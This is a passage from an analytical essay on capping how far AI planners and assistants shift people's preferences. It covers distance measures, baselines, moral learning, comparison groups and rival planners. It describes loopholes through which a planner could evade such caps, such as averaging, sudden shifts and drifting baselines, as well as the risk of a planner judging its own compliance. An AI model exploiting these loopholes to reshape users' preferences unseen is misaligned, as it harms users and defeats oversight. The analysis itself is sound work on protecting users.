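The gradual planner breaks both caps in the ninth year. The sudden planner shifts her preferences by 24 minutes in the first year, then stops, and never breaks the cap on single steps. Kanwal and Tran intend that cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far her preferences are from the baseline at each moment, so they can move the whole distance at once. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the change in that distance from one year to the next. If that change were capped at 0.05 hours (3 minutes), the gradual planner could continue until the ninth year, while the sudden planner would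 break the cap in the first.

The total counts a lasting change again every year, so a single shift of three minutes would use up the whole budget in forty years. That makes sense if lasting influence is the main worry, but it also means that a useful lesson takes up more of the budget the longer someone remembers it.

Comparing averages creates a larger loophole. If an AI is equally likely to make someone want five hours more or five hours less, the average doesn't change, so the gap is zero. The same happens if a regulator averages over a town where the planner has pushed half the residents to want more hours and half to want fewer. A cap should therefore be based on the full spread of outcomes or on how each individual changes.

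The choice of d also matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest different measures for different ways of representing preferences. Suppose that without a planner, a councillor would choose the library, steady and roads plans with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One planner shifts a probability of 0.2 from the library plan to the roads plan, and another shifts 0.2 from the library plan to the steady plan.

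| Measure | How it works | Library to roads | Library to steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹ distance | Adds up the absolute differences | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Euclidean distance | Square root of the summed squared differences | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Compares each set of probabilities with their midpoint; 0 if identical, 1 if they don't overlap | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Wasserstein distance | Probability moved × how far it moved | 0.40 | 0.20 |

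In the Wasserstein figures, neighbouring plans are one unit apart and library and roads are two, so a move to the opposite plan is twice as large as a move to the middle one. The other measures lack this property. They mostly reflect how much probability moved, rather than how far, so a cap based on them would be nearly as strict about a councillor who became a little less keen on the library as about one who turned against it.

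Kanwal and Tran combine the caps with other conditions. One is that the person, looking back from the end of the period, must not regret how things went by more than a set amount. Alice's assistant would meet this condition, so protecting her earlier self depends on the caps. Another is that the AI must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, which covers changes in choice that come from false beliefs. They present the proposal as a sketch and leave the sizes of the limits open. The system also has to infer preferences, because no one can observe them directly. A planner that estimated its own influence would be judging its own compliance, and an outside auditor would need access to the same records.

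### What would people have wanted without AI?

Every cap of this kind needs a baseline, and there is no obvious one. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor's influence with a human tutor's rather than with no teaching. Carroll and colleagues report that researchers studying whether social media feeds amplify some content have used several baselines, including a chronological feed, a random feed, a rival algorithm and no platform. The same feed could stay within a cap under one baseline and exceed it under another, so whoever picks the baseline partly decides the result.

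Comparing AI users with non-users becomes a less reliable way to measure AI's influence as more people use AI. Suppose people in a town wanted to work 30 hours a week before AI planners arrived, and thirty years later planner users want to work 34. A regulator finds a few residents who never used a planner, and they want to work 33.5, which suggests that planners added only half an hour. But these residents' friends, employers and newspapers all rely on planners, so most of the four-hour rise may have reached them indirectly. Some of the rise may also have had nothing to do with AI. The comparison can't separate these causes, because it measures only the effect of using a planner oneself in a town where planners are already common.

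Measuring change from the original 30 hours avoids hiding the spread of influence, but it also attributes thirty years of changes in wages, families and fashion to planners. Resetting the baseline each year to whatever people currently want removes those changes but allows small shifts to add up. A planner allowed to move people by 0.1 hours a year from each new baseline could move them by three hours in thirty years.

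Introducing planners town by town would give the best baseline, but only while some towns don't have them yet. Once every town has planners, any baseline will be a model's estimate of how people would have changed without them, and its errors will grow each year.

Even a clearly defined baseline can be a bad one. Kanwal and Tran say that comparison with no intervention doesn't suit people whose preferences are already developing under addiction, discrimination or violence. For them, a cap on how far AI could shift preferences from that baseline would protect those existing influences.

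### Would a cap also block moral learning?

A cap takes into account only how far someone's preferences have moved, not why. Preferences may move further when a person gives up a prejudice than when they get hooked on gambling videos. Edelman and colleagues make a related criticism of any method that represents people only by their preferences. Under such a method, a society's turn from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like an arbitrary change of taste.

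The cap is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because it applies only to the difference an AI makes. If people give up a prejudice after meeting new neighbours, they would also have done so under the baseline, so the difference is zero.

A cap can protect moral learning. If everyone else's values change while an assistant keeps its user's values the same, she moves further from the baseline and the assistant breaks the cap. Tomašev and colleagues simulated something similar by abruptly changing the conditions to which people's values had to adapt. People whose assistants pulled them only weakly towards their old values soon recovered. Those whose assistants pulled strongly remained badly adapted and kept using the assistants. A rule against changing users would not cover this, but a cap on the distance from a moving baseline would.

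A cap does restrict learning that depends on the AI itself, which could be a real loss. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A cap that applied only to preferences would allow this, because it was a change in belief. But an AI that can argue people out of a false belief can probably also help them see that they have been treating someone unfairly, and that may change what they want.

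Edelman and colleagues would deal with this by using "thick" models of value, which record not only a person's preferences but also the reasons behind a choice and its connections to other things the person cares about. A system could then distinguish someone who reconsidered what matters, and would stand by the result after further thought, from someone who drifted under pressure. The approach is mostly theoretical so far. It could also be undermined if an AI supplies the reasons along with the options. The woman with the thirty-five-hour week may give an excellent account of why work matters that came entirely from her planner.

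A cap might work better as a trigger for review than as a ban. When a gap passed the limit, the system would have to stop pushing in that direction until outside reviewers had examined what had changed and how. They would ask whether the person knew about the influence, had heard objections to it and could easily go back. Reviewers would make mistakes and have their own prejudices, but they could treat Bob and Diana differently, which a formula can't do if it uses only the structure of their cases.

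People could also authorise some influence in advance. Diana might tell her trainer on a good day to nudge her on bad ones. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such arrangements, in which people ask others to hold them to a plan they expect to resist. Alice made one when she asked for her future fast food orders to be refused. These arrangements should probably expire after a set time, so that Alice doesn't have to keep following rules she made at thirty.

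### Comparison groups, unframed choices and rival planners

Limits on a planner's influence are of little use if nobody can tell when it has exceeded them. Regulators could require large planners to give a random group of users the same options as everyone else, but in random order and with no AI framing, recommendation or default. Comparing these users with everyone else would show which way the planner is biased. Researchers have already run studies that go further by removing a system entirely. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing.

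People in a comparison group may make worse choices without a good default, so it would be unfair to keep the same people in it for thirty years. Rotating people through the group is fairer, but those who have just joined it are still influenced by the planner. Even if the group gets unframed lists, researchers learn nothing from it about options that the planner leaves off everyone's list.

Periodic unframed choices would reach everyone. Every few years, the council might vote on plans presented in random order, with no labels or default, including some the planner had not drawn up. In the Afghan savings experiment, the gap between the two default groups shrank sharply once everyone had to decide again, though the end of the matching payments may explain part of that. Some gap remained, which suggests that a fresh choice doesn't fully remove the effect of an earlier default.

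An unframed vote also gives councillors practice in judging for themselves. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people's powers of judgment, like their muscles, improve only with use. Councillors who are out of practice would need help reading the budgets and more than one attempt. If their preferences have changed, the vote will match the planner's lean, and the change will show only in comparison with a vote from year one or from a council with a different planner.

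Having several competing planners would apply von Weizsäcker's idea to AI, though it seems nobody has tested whether this protects people's preferences. Competing planners could offset one another's separate biases, but not a bias they all share.

Related evidence gives some reason to expect AI planners to share biases. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which recommendation systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied, and in which AI tools improved individual creative work but made it less varied overall. People may also choose the planner that agrees with them, as many study participants did when choosing among chatbots, and then hear only one side. A town could avoid this by rotating planners or by asking two for every budget, ideally two trained for different goals, such as saving money and getting residents out of the house. If both favoured roads, the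 council still couldn't tell whether roads were the better choice or the planners shared a bias, unless someone had kept drafting budgets without them.
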